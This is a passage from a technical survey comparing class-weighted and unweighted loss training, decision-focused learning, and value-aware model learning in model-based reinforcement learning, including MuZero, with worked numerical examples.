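A large w₁ has two opposing effects on this slope. It multiplies log r, but it also pushes r towards one, where log r is close to zero. At a posterior of 50%, weights of 99 and 1 already give a report of 99%, so there is little left to gain from learning that a patient is more likely to be sick.

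Learning means dividing patients who looked alike into groups with different posteriors. If a feature of the scans splits patients with posterior q into equal groups at q − δ and q + δ, the average of H falls by roughly δ²/2 times the curvature of H. The curvature is

w₀w₁ / [q(1 − q) · (w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)q)]

Dividing this by 1/(q(1 − q)), the curvature of unweighted log loss, gives the reward for learning relative to the unweighted loss. The table uses weights of 1.98 and 0.02. These keep the 99-to-1 ratio but average one, so the overall size of the loss does not distort the comparison.

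| Posterior | Reward for learning, relative to unweighted log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.80 |
| 1% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.02 |

Suppose the program gives every patient in a group a posterior of 50%, and could learn to divide them into groups at 30% and 70%. This would lower the average unweighted loss by 0.082 but the weighted loss by only 0.003. Dividing patients at 0.5% into groups at 0.1% and 0.9% would lower the unweighted loss by 0.0018 and the weighted loss by 0.0026. With these weights, learning lowers both losses equally at exactly 1%, the doctor's threshold. It lowers the weighted loss more than the unweighted loss below 1%, and less above it. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training gives a stronger incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and that it might therefore work well where the early stages of learning are very easy.

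This flattening may not harm the doctor, who treats patients at 30% and 70% alike. A program with limited capacity might do well to ignore the difference between them and concentrate on patients near 1%. Experiments are needed to determine whether weighting helps or harms in practice.

### Five runs with weights and five without

Autor and colleagues trained a 121-layer neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with "no finding". They also trained a transformer, a more recent type of network, on the CIFAR collections of small photographs, which have 10 and 100 classes. In most of the tests, one class was weighted 99 times as heavily as any other. They scaled the weights so that a program reporting only each class's overall frequency would start with the same expected loss under either method.

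They compared training programs with the weights to training them on unweighted log loss and applying the same weights to their reports afterwards. They ran each method five times per task, and the table gives the averages. "Utility" is the average value of a program's classifications, with each correct answer counted by the weight of its class.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
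|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (dense patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All X-ray classes, weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
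| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower weighted loss on every task, even though only the other programs had trained on that loss. For pneumonia the reduction was 7%, and there was a gap after every pass through the training data. For cats it was 27%, although the absolute difference was small. On every task except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with weights applied afterwards beat the best of the five with weights in training. For infiltration the average difference was 1.4% and the ranges overlapped.

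The differences in utility were much smaller, because most improvements in a probability don't change the decision. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, and did not rise for infiltration or cardiomegaly. The utility figures are also noisy. Pneumonia accounts for about 0.3% of the training images, so a test set of about 18,000 images would contain only 50 or 60 cases, each counting 99 times. Every figure is the best a run achieved on the test images at any point in training, which overstates how well both methods perform.

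The adjustment after training is essential. Autor and colleagues found that unadjusted pneumonia reports from unweighted training did significantly worse on both measures than reports from weighted training. In earlier work that treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, three of the four researchers found only small differences between the methods, and they suggest that weighting does more harm as the task becomes more complex.

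A simpler explanation than weaker incentives may be that heavy weights make a program depend on few images. With pneumonia in 0.3% of the images and weights of 99 to 1, about 23% of the total weight falls on that 0.3%, so chance features of a few hundred scans strongly influence what the program learns. Statisticians have long known that unweighted estimates are more precise than weighted ones when all the data are equally reliable. Autor and colleagues reject this explanation because it would predict that unweighted training should win even without the adjustment. Their objection isn't convincing, because the unadjusted reports lose by aiming at 5% when a report of 84% would minimise the weighted loss, and estimating the 5% more precisely wouldn't change that.

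Neither explanation accounts for the sizes of the gains. Cats make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images and infiltration about a tenth of the X-rays, and the weights were 99 to 1 in both cases. Yet the gain was 27% for cats and 1.4% for infiltration. The difficulty of the images presumably matters too.

### Why less learning would harm every decision

Gans turns the incentive explanation into a general theorem. He describes a trained program by the spread of posteriors it produces. Let Q be the posterior for a patient picked at random. Its average must equal the overall rate of the disease, and a program that has learned nothing gives every patient that rate. The more a program has learned, the more its posteriors spread out around the average. Training with a loss whose minimum expected value is H chooses Q to minimise

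E[H(Q)] + C(Q)

where C(Q) stands for whatever makes learning difficult, such as limited data, limited capacity or penalties for complexity.

Write H₀ for the unweighted loss and H₁ for the weighted one. The main assumption, *diminishing value of information*, is that the difference D = H₁ − H₀ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. In other words, the weights reduce the reward for learning, and reduce it by more when there is more to learn. If Q₀ and Q₁ are the posteriors that result from the two losses, each must be the better choice under its own loss:

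E[H₁(Q₁)] + C(Q₁) ≤ E[H₁(Q₀)] + C(Q₀)
E[H₀(Q₀)] + C(Q₀) ≤ E[H₀(Q₁)] + C(Q₁)

Adding these together cancels the costs of learning and leaves

E[D(Q₁)] ≤ E[D(Q₀)]

A function that curves upwards has a higher average over more spread-out values, so Q₁ cannot be a more spread-out version of Q₀. Gans also assumes that one of the two is a more spread-out version of the other, so Q₀ must be the more spread-out one. Weighted training therefore draws the posteriors in towards the average, which he calls a contraction.

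The separation theorem needs one more step. The expected utility of the best action is the highest of several straight lines in q, one for each action, so it is also convex. More spread-out posteriors therefore give at least as much expected utility in every decision about the disease, whatever the costs of error. Under these assumptions, unweighted training followed by the right threshold never leaves a user worse off than weighted training, even when the weights come from the user's own costs.

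Suppose 0.8% of patients have pneumonia, and an unweighted program sorts them into two equal groups with posteriors of 0.2% and 1.4%. The doctor's threshold for treatment is 1%, so she treats the second group, and the average loss is 0.59 per patient. Suppose weighted training only separates the groups into posteriors of 0.7% and 0.9%, after the tilt from the weights is removed. The doctor then treats nobody, and the average loss rises to 0.79. Changing the threshold can't recover the difference, because the weighted program does not distinguish the patients at 1.4%.

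### The scale of the weights

Multiplying both weights by the same number does not change the best report, but it changes the reward for learning relative to C. Gans shows that D is convex only if neither weight is greater than one. The three pairs of weights below all have a ratio of 99 to 1.

| Weight on pneumonia | Weight on other patients | Reward for learning, compared with unweighted log loss |
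|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/99 | lower at every posterior |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | higher below 1%, lower above |
| 99 | 1 | higher at every posterior |

An engineer who multiplies the loss on pneumonia images by 99 and changes nothing else is in the bottom row, where the theorem's main assumption fails and its reasoning would support using the weights. If the weights average one, a program might learn finer distinctions among low-risk patients and coarser ones among the rest. Then neither the weighted nor the unweighted program's posteriors would be a more spread-out version of the other's, and the theorem would not apply. The doctor with the 1% threshold might prefer the weighted program, while a doctor with a 50% threshold might prefer the unweighted one.

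Autor and colleagues doubt that larger weights could restore the incentive to learn, since engineers would compensate by having the program learn in smaller steps. The X-ray programs also used Adam, a training method that adapts its steps to the typical size of the adjustments, which largely cancels any overall factor in the loss. But if scale makes no difference, a lower reward at every posterior can't do harm in itself, and only the change in *relative* rewards could. The dependence on a few heavily weighted images is therefore a more plausible cause of the X-ray results. In Gans's model, scale matters because penalties for complexity do not grow with the weights, though how far that holds will vary with the training method.

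The same difficulty arises in choosing between two unweighted losses. Log loss rewards learning more than squared error does at every posterior, so Gans concludes that it leads to more informative predictions. But tripling the squared error would reverse the comparison at a posterior of 50%.

An experimenter can test for the contraction by first correcting both programs' reports to match observed frequencies, then choosing any cutoff k and averaging the amount by which each program's posteriors exceed it, counting those below k as zero. If weighting causes a contraction, the unweighted program's average should be at least as high as the weighted program's at every k. Gans notes that if the unweighted program's average is higher at some cutoffs and lower at others, contraction is the wrong description. Comparing the programs' average losses cannot reveal such a reversal.

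### Users who cannot apply a threshold

The separation theorem assumes that the user applies the right threshold without effort. Gans cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which many radiologists overrode a program's confident and accurate probabilities in favour of their own, less accurate judgments. Radiologists and the program together did so poorly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases to one or the other alone.

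To allow for this, Gans adds a cost of attention that rises with the amount of information in the program's output. That amount, I, is the average KL divergence between the posterior and the overall rate of the disease. If λ is the cost per unit, and the user finds both programs worth using, the weighted program is better when

λ · (I₀ − I₁) > E[V(Q₀)] − E[V(Q₁)]

where V(q) is the highest expected utility available at posterior q. The left side is the effort the user saves and the right side is the utility lost because the program has learned less. A very busy user may also ignore a detailed program altogether and act on the overall rate, but still consult a cruder one.

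This result holds only if users must work from the program's raw output. A hospital could train its program without weights and have the screen show "treat" whenever the posterior exceeds 1%. The radiologist would then have almost nothing to work out, and the hospital would keep the better program. Gans makes the same point about simplified displays. The theorem's reversal is therefore mostly a reason to design the display well, and it supports weighted training only where nobody can change what the user sees.

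### Human feedback as a weighting

Gans asks the same question about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the KL-penalised training that tilts a language model towards texts people prefer. If the reward measures quality correctly and the model's purpose stays the same, every such tilt increases average quality. The alternative is to leave the original model unchanged, draw several texts from it and pick the best one for the current purpose.

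The model whose helpful replies rose from 10% to 90% under a strong tilt (β = 0.25) originally gave rude replies 30% of the time. If a novelist wanted dialogue for a rude character, ten draws from the original model would include at least one rude reply with a probability of 97%, but the tilted model produces one only about once in 60,000 draws. Gans proves that if the purpose may change, and a different text would be best for the new purpose, a sufficiently strong tilt does worse on average than choosing the best text once the purpose is known. He calls this shortfall a "capability tax".

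The comparison favours the separate approach by assuming that finding the best text the model could possibly write takes no time or computation. That would be an advantage even if the purpose never changed. A real system has to generate the candidates, and the original model would need ten draws on average to produce one helpful reply. Gans acknowledges that training on the reward can be the better choice when there is no time to search.

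Errors in the reward are another reason to keep the tilt weak. If raters favour an irrelevant trait, such as a confident tone, the tilt makes confident texts more probable along with good ones, and a stronger tilt increases both effects. Where confidence and quality no longer go together, the training can make the model worse.

### Training on the decision itself

Weighting log loss is a rather crude way to include the user's costs, because it still scores the program on the probabilities it reports. *Decision-focused learning* scores it on the decisions that follow from its predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2021) developed a well-known version in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, for problems such as finding the quickest route when travel times are uncertain. Their loss is the regret from the chosen route, which is how much longer it takes than the quickest one. The argument for decision-focused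 learning is strongest when the program cannot represent the truth and so must be wrong about something.

A driver chooses each day between a motorway and a back road. The motorway is a minute quicker in light or moderate traffic and ten minutes slower in heavy traffic. The three traffic levels are equally common, and the driver's program can only fit a straight line across them.

| Traffic | True extra time on motorway | Line with lowest squared error | A line trained on decisions |
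|---|---|---|---|
| Light | −1 | −2.8 | −6 |
| Moderate | −1 | 2.7 | −2 |
| Heavy | 10 | 8.2 | 2 |

If the driver relies on the line with the lowest squared error, they take the back road in moderate traffic and lose a minute. A line trained on decisions can have more than four times the squared error and still lead the driver to the quicker road every day.

The inaccuracy matters if the decision changes. Suppose the back road introduces a toll that the driver considers as bad as five extra minutes. The back road is still worth taking in heavy traffic, and the more accurate line gives the right answer at every traffic level. The line trained on decisions predicts a saving of only two minutes in heavy traffic, so the driver stays on the motorway and ends up worse off by the equivalent of five minutes. A program that could fit a separate number for each traffic level would learn the true times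 by ordinary fitting and get the decision right with or without the toll.

### When the model can be right

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three procedures. The first two use a family of probability models. Estimate-then-optimize picks the model that makes the data most probable, then finds the best decision under that model. Integrated-estimation-optimization picks the model whose recommended decision would have had the lowest loss on the data. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision that would have had the lowest loss on the data.

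If the model family contains the true distribution and there is plenty of data, fitting first has the lowest average regret and using no model has the highest. The same order holds for the probability that regret exceeds any given level. If the family does not contain the true distribution, the order reverses.

The captain's fuel estimate shows why a correct model favours fitting first. With overestimates nine times as costly as underestimates and a standard deviation of 2 hours, the best estimate was 2.56 hours below the mean. Suppose the captain knows the standard deviation but must learn the mean. A captain who fits first averages the lengths of past voyages and subtracts 2.56 hours. A captain who trains on the decision picks the estimate that would have cost least on those voyages, which is the length that 10% of them fell below. Given enough voyages, both arrive at 17.44 hours, but the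 first captain uses the exact length of every voyage, while the second uses little more than whether each was longer or shorter than the estimate. Over a long record, the second captain's squared error is on average about 2.9 times as large. Regret is proportional to squared error when errors are small, so the second captain needs nearly three times as many voyages to do as well.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove the general result along these lines. Near the best decision, regret is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the model's parameters. The first procedure fits its model by maximum likelihood, and no standard method has smaller errors in large samples. But if a leak sometimes drains the tank, the time is no longer normally distributed, and subtracting 2.56 from the mean gives the wrong quantile however long the record is, while a captain who trains on the decision still converges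 on the right one.

This may also explain why, in the X-ray experiments, applying the weights after training worked better than training with them. Minimising unweighted log loss is the same as maximising likelihood, and a very flexible network may come close enough to containing the true distribution for maximum likelihood to have the advantage. The experiments do not establish this, and weighted log loss also differs from training on the cost of each decision.

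### How much data each method needs

Fitting first can have an even larger advantage when the decision is a choice among fixed options, such as routes. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, study problems where the cost of a decision is linear in the unknown quantities. With a correct model and no other assumptions, they show that regret falls at about the same rate for fitting first and for training on the decision, in proportion to 1/√n for n observations. That rate covers the worst case, where the options are nearly tied most of the time. Near-ties are seldom that common in actual problems. If they are as rare as in a typical smooth problem, regret falls as 1/n for fitting first and roughly as 1/n^(2/3) for training on the decision. Cutting regret to a tenth then takes ten times as much data with fitting first and about 32 times as much with training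 on the decision.

The simplest example amounts to a driver deciding how heavy traffic must be before leaving the motorway. Fitting first uses the duration of each journey. Training on the decision looks for the switching point that would have given the lowest total time on past days, but it cannot distinguish among points that fall between two neighbouring traffic levels in the record. In 500 simulations at each sample size n from 32 to 2,048, regret fell as n^(−1.02) for fitting first and n^(−0.67) for training on the decision, almost exactly as the theory predicts.

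Hu and colleagues also tested programs on finding the lowest-cost path across a grid with 40 links, whose costs depended on five known features in a complicated way. Training directly on the decision required too much computation, so they used SPO+, a smoother substitute designed by Elmachtoub and Grigas. For each dataset size, from 50 to 1,000 examples, they averaged the results over 50 simulated datasets.

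| Type of model | Lower regret |
|---|---|
| Contains the true relationship | fitting first |
| Straight-line relationship, which is wrong | SPO+ |
| Flexible model that can approximate the truth | fitting first |

SPO+ gave the best decisions with the straight-line model, but they could still be bad in absolute terms. As with approximate posteriors, replacing the model helped more than changing the loss, since fitting a flexible model first did almost as well as fitting the correct one. The comparison may be a little unfair to SPO+, because Hu and colleagues had to train SPO+ by a less exact method when they used the flexible model with more than 500 examples. They also point out that the guarantee for SPO+ holds only when the model is correct, which is when they would expect fitting first to do better anyway.

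Some users can't switch to a flexible model. A hospital may insist on a short decision tree that its staff can check by hand, and such a tree will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. Hu and colleagues recommend training on the decision here. This training may also be more practical when costs are not linear and there are many options, because fitting a predictor first would require the whole distribution of outcomes instead of a few averages. But a user with predicted travel times can work out what would happen if a road closed, which isn't possible with a program that only recommends routes.

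Most of these comparisons assume that the data include the cost of every option. A real driver learns only how long the chosen road took. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) deals with this case. One method adjusts the program using only the cost of each decision it made. Its adjustments are right on average but very noisy, because it makes little use of the structure of the problem. The paper's alternative estimates the expected cost of every option from the accumulated feedback, then trains the program's decisions on those estimates. Errors in the estimates can bias the training, but it may be much less noisy. With this method, even decision-focused training depends on a model fitted for accuracy.

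## World models trained for the values they must predict

The driver choosing between the motorway and the back road makes one decision a day, and it has no effect on the next day's traffic. A robot learning to walk makes many decisions a second, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Its world model therefore has to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a:

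P(s′ | s, a)

In *model-based reinforcement learning*, a program fits such a model to recorded experience and then plans by trying out actions in the model instead of in the world. The plan depends on the *value* V(s) of each state, the total reward the program can expect from there on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ slightly below one for each step of delay. The value of taking action a in state s is then

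Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summing over the next states s′

The model affects the plan only through this sum, which is an expected utility with V in place of u. But engineers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which ignores V.

### Accurate models that lead to bad plans

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward its plans earned. Models with a higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data covering the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward.

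Lambert and colleagues also tried to make a good cartpole model plan worse without making it less accurate. By changing only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, they cut the reward its plans earned from 176 to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood. Because they searched for this failure, the experiment shows that accurate models can produce bad plans, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such models.

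The usual argument for maximum likelihood is a theorem called the *simulation lemma*, which limits how far a model can misjudge a policy (a rule for choosing actions). Let ε be the average KL divergence between the true and predicted next states, and R the largest possible reward. In the version that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) give in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the error in the policy's value is at most

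√2 · γ · R · √ε / (1 − γ)²

plus a term that grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data. A perfect model therefore makes no error, but the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that no policy can be worth more than 100. An average KL divergence of only 0.0001 allows an error of 140, so the bound rules out nothing.

The mismatch arises from approximation, as with the reactor operator's bell curve. According to *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), learning from single transitions is optimal in theory for a Bayesian agent. But such an agent would have to track its uncertainty about the model while planning, which is generally intractable.

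As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near the best trajectory. The weights apply to inputs, so they only direct a limited model's accuracy to where the robot is likely to go. The method helped when there was little training data, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which is what the planner is meant to find.

### Scoring a model by the values it predicts

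Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2017, *value-aware model learning*. It penalises a model P̂ only for getting the expected value of the next state wrong:

L(P̂) = [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]²

averaged over the states and actions in the data. The program doesn't know V when it starts to learn, so the original version takes the largest gap over a whole family F of possible value functions:

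L(P̂) = max over V in F of [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]²

This is cautious and hard to compute when F consists of neural networks. Farahmand's 2018 *iterative* version instead trains a model with the program's current estimate of V, uses that model to improve the estimate, and repeats both steps.

Suppose a delivery drone can drop a parcel over a garden, where it will land on the lawn, on the patio or in the pond. The parcel would survive the lawn and the patio equally well, but the pond would ruin it.

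| | Value | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Patio | 10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Pond | −100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the truth | | 0 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| Expected value of the drop | | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

B is less than half as far from the truth as A, but it overestimates the value of the drop by 4.4, while A gets the value exactly right. The value-aware loss is therefore 0 for A and 19.4 for B. If taking the parcel to a depot is worth 6, a drone that plans with A will correctly go to the depot. One that plans with B will drop the parcel, which is worth 1.5 less on average.

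Unlike the doctor's weighted log loss, this loss is minimised in expectation by reporting the true probabilities, but any other distribution that gives the pond 5% does equally well. The loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper, like a loss that scores the action taken. It makes finer distinctions than the action-based loss because it ties only reports with the same expected value, not all reports that lead to the same action.

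The ties matter when the drone's job changes. Suppose it starts to carry sealed glass bottles, which survive the lawn and the pond but break on the patio. The values are now 10 for the lawn, −100 for the patio and 10 for the pond, and the true expected value of a drop is −39.5. B's estimate is −41.7, an error of 2.2, and A's is −61.5, an error of 22. If the battery were failing and the only alternative was worth −50, the drone should drop the bottles. If it planned with A, it would keep them and do 10.5 worse on average.

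### How many goals a model has to serve

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) generalise the idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number, the *Bellman update* is

T_π v(s) = the average over π's actions of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The corresponding loss adds up the gaps between the true update and the model's update T̃:

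L = Σ Σ ‖ T_π v − T̃_π v ‖, summing over the policies π and the functions v

where the double bars measure the size of the gap across all states.

For parcels alone, A is value equivalent to the truth. A model that must also predict the correct value for bottles has to assign 5% to the pond and 45% to the patio, which leaves 50% for the lawn, so two kinds of cargo are enough to determine all three probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as an engineer adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left. They also show that a model that is correct for several functions is correct for every weighted sum of them, so the drone's model for parcels and bottles would be correct for any other cargo. With a thousand possible landing places instead of three, it would take up to 999 suitably different cargoes to determine all the probabilities.

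The set of policies also matters. If no policy in the set sends the drone over the neighbour's garden, a value-equivalent model can be wrong about everything that happens there.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the program could have learned one. If the drone's network, for example, could represent only A and B, maximum likelihood would pick B, although A is perfect for parcels. Given enough data, a network that could represent the true probabilities would learn them by maximum likelihood and would handle every cargo. The case for value-aware learning therefore depends on the model being limited, as it did with the driver's straight line.

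### Why the early versions failed in practice

Lovatto and colleagues reported in 2020 that value-aware learning did badly on simulated robots. Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found the same in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* when they simply replaced maximum likelihood with a value-aware loss in existing programs. The replacement worked only on easy tasks such as balancing a pole.

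They blamed stale value estimates. The program fits V using its current model, then updates the model many times before refitting V, so the model learns from values computed with an older version of itself. Modhe and colleagues refitted V after every 20 model updates in the program SLBO and after every 5 in MBPO. In SLBO, the value-aware losses then earned more reward than plain maximum likelihood on most tasks. In MBPO, they came close to maximum likelihood on several tasks but did very badly on a four-legged robot and on half-cheetah. Each comparison used only five random seeds.

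The loss that Modhe and colleagues proposed would favour the wrong model in a world with more randomness. It is the absolute difference between the value of the observed next state and the model's expected value, and its average is lowest when the model's expected value equals the median. For the drone's parcels the median value is 10, so the best model under this loss would never predict the pond. Where each action has only one possible result, the mean and the median are the same, so the problem doesn't arise.

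Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identified a different fault, which arises because the program learns V only from states it has visited, leaving V's values for other states arbitrary. A model can achieve a low loss by predicting an impossible state that happens to have the right value. When the program next updates V, that value changes and the prediction becomes bad. In an experiment with a swinging pendulum, a small neural network learned to predict states the pendulum could not reach, and its loss rose rapidly once V changed. A linear model, which was less free to make such predictions, remained stable.

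Their remedy avoids using V at the predicted state. It uses the slope of V at the state that really followed, which is in the data. If f is the predicted next state, then for small errors

V(f) − V(s′) ≈ Σ (∂V/∂s_d) · (f_d − s′_d), summing over the coordinates d

Squaring this would still leave too many ties. Suppose the value rises by 3 for each metre east and by 1 for each metre north. A prediction 1 metre too far east and 3 metres too far south then has no error at all. Voelcker and colleagues therefore penalise each coordinate separately:

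L(f) = Σ (∂V/∂s_d)² · (f_d − s′_d)²

The same prediction now has a loss of 9 + 9 = 18. This loss is ordinary squared error with extra weight on the coordinates that affect the value most. If no slope is zero, the loss is zero only when the prediction matches the observed state exactly.

They tested value-gradient weighting on Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. It did as well as maximum likelihood with the usual large networks. When the networks were reduced from four layers of 200 units to two layers of 64, the robot using maximum likelihood couldn't stay upright, while the one using value gradients performed almost as well as before. In another test, they added numbers to the robot's observations that were hard to predict and irrelevant to hopping. Adding five harmed neither method. With fifteen, value-gradient weighting earned far more reward than maximum likelihood. With twenty, neither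 method could reliably keep the robot upright, because the program had too little data to learn which numbers mattered.

Voelcker and colleagues assume that transitions have little randomness. Their method needs this assumption because its weights depend on the outcome, which distorts the best prediction when outcomes are random. Suppose an object ends up at position 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the value function is V(s) = s + s². The slopes of V at these positions are 1 and 3. The weights are the squared slopes, 1 and 9, so the prediction that minimises the weighted squared error is 0.9. The value at 0.9 is 1.71, but the true expected value is 1.

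### What MuZero's model learns

The best-known success of value-aware learning is MuZero, a DeepMind program that matched the best earlier programs at go, chess and shogi and set new records on Atari video games. One part of its network turns the current observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state*. A second part takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward, but not the next observation. A third part estimates the value of a latent state and gives each action a probability, called the *policy prior*.

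To train the network, MuZero follows a recorded game for a few steps inside its model and adds up three losses at each step:

L = Σ [ reward loss + policy loss + value loss ]

MuZero's reward loss compares the predicted reward with the real one. The policy loss compares the policy prior with how often the search tried each action. The value loss compares the estimated value with the rewards from the next few real steps plus a later value estimate. No loss compares the predicted latent state with anything, so the transition has no explicit target (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). In chess, the latent state has to represent a pawn's position only insofar as it affects the score or the choice of moves.

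*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) considers models that give the right long-run value for every policy in a set. It shows that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the loss that measures how far a model is from having this property. Reducing the bound to zero would therefore produce a value-equivalent model, but training does not reach zero in practice.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate MuZero's learned models are. They trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on a lunar landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all without randomness. The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over a short horizon. Over longer horizons the errors grew, even when the agent followed the policy that had produced its training data. The errors were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent rarely took. On cartpole and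 the lunar lander, a model from early in training poorly estimated the value of the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because an agent can't discover a better policy by searching with a model that misestimates that policy's value.

He and colleagues then tested planning itself. They replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the search had to rely on the model. When they also removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions alike, it failed completely on the lunar lander and Breakout. On cartpole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the game's true rules. With the prior restored, planning did better than the prior alone on cartpole and the lunar lander, but not on Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search among familiar actions,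 where the model is more accurate.

The test was hard because some searches looked up to 128 steps ahead in models trained on 10. Results from three simple games are also weak evidence about go or chess. Still, the results suggest that MuZero's model helps refine an existing policy but is much less useful for working out a new one.

### Value-aware losses for models that involve chance

MuZero's model is deterministic, meaning that it predicts a single next state. A model that gives probabilities to several next states raises a further problem, which Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. They call a loss *calibrated* if minimising it leads to a correct model or value function whenever the program can represent one. (This is a different property from the calibration of a forecaster's probabilities.) They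 place the iterative loss and MuZero's value loss in one family:

L = [ V(ŝ) − target(s) ]²

where ŝ is a state the model reaches after m simulated steps and s is the real state after m steps. The target is the value of s in the iterative loss. In MuZero's it also includes b steps of real rewards after s.

The difficulty is that a program seldom averages V over everything its model predicts. It draws one simulated outcome and compares that with one real outcome. For the drone, the two values differ by 110 if one parcel lands in the pond and the other doesn't, and otherwise they are equal. If the model gives the pond a probability of r, the expected loss is

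110² · [ 0.95r + 0.05(1 − r) ] = 12,100 · (0.05 + 0.9r)

which is lowest at r = 0. In general, sampling adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the loss, so training favours models with too little variety. A drone trained this way would learn to ignore its one serious risk.

The program can estimate the extra variance by drawing more than one sample from its own model, and subtract it. With two simulated outcomes worth v₁ and v₂, the corrected loss comes to

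(v₁ − V(s′)) · (v₂ − V(s′))

Averaged over the model's samples, this is the squared error of the model's expected value, so the best model gives the pond 5% again.

MuZero uses the same loss to learn V, and the correction does not make this work. Even if the drone's model is perfect, a simulated landing on the lawn may be compared with a real landing in the pond. Training V on these drops alone would therefore give the lawn, the patio and the pond the same average value of 4.5, so the drone could not use V to choose between them. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and, for V, an ordinary loss that compares each real state with what followed it.

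Deterministic models avoid both problems, even in a random world. Voelcker and colleagues prove that if states and values vary continuously, there is always a single state whose value equals the average value of the possible next states. For a parcel, this might be a spot at the edge of the pond where landing is worth 4.5. A model that predicted this spot every time would be wrong about where nearly every parcel lands, but it would always give the right average value. The same model would give the wrong value for bottles, because they are safe at the water's edge.

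They compared the losses on 1,000 small random problems. The corrected iterative loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. The correction mattered less on seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. It clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid but made little difference to that loss on the dog, and it had only a slight effect on the iterative loss. Probabilistic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog, although the simulator is deterministic. A deterministic model with the iterative loss did best on the humanoid.

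The iterative loss also did better in the 2025 experiments than earlier results had suggested. It was stable with modern networks and performed at least as well as the MuZero-style loss. On the humanoid, however, this value-aware loss achieved little without an auxiliary loss for accuracy, which trains the model to predict an encoded version of the next state.

The two losses can conflict in a deterministic model. For the object that ends up at 0 or 1, the most accurate single prediction is 0.5, where V is 0.75. The right value is 1, which V reaches at a prediction of about 0.62. The two predictions would coincide if V were a linear function of the encoded state, but such an encoding may be hard for a network to learn.

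### Giving an old model a new goal

A program with an accurate model can take on a new goal by replacing the rewards and planning again. Luo and colleagues count this among the advantages of learning a model, since a model separate from the policy can evaluate other policies, while a value function is tied to the policy that produced it. Value-aware training gives up some of this advantage. The Hopper robot could handle fifteen distracting numbers because its model learned to neglect them. If the robot later had to track one of those numbers, it would start with a model that had barely been trained to predict it.

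*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the related point that the narrow accuracy of models fitted to one policy's data is often acceptable while the task stays the same, but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

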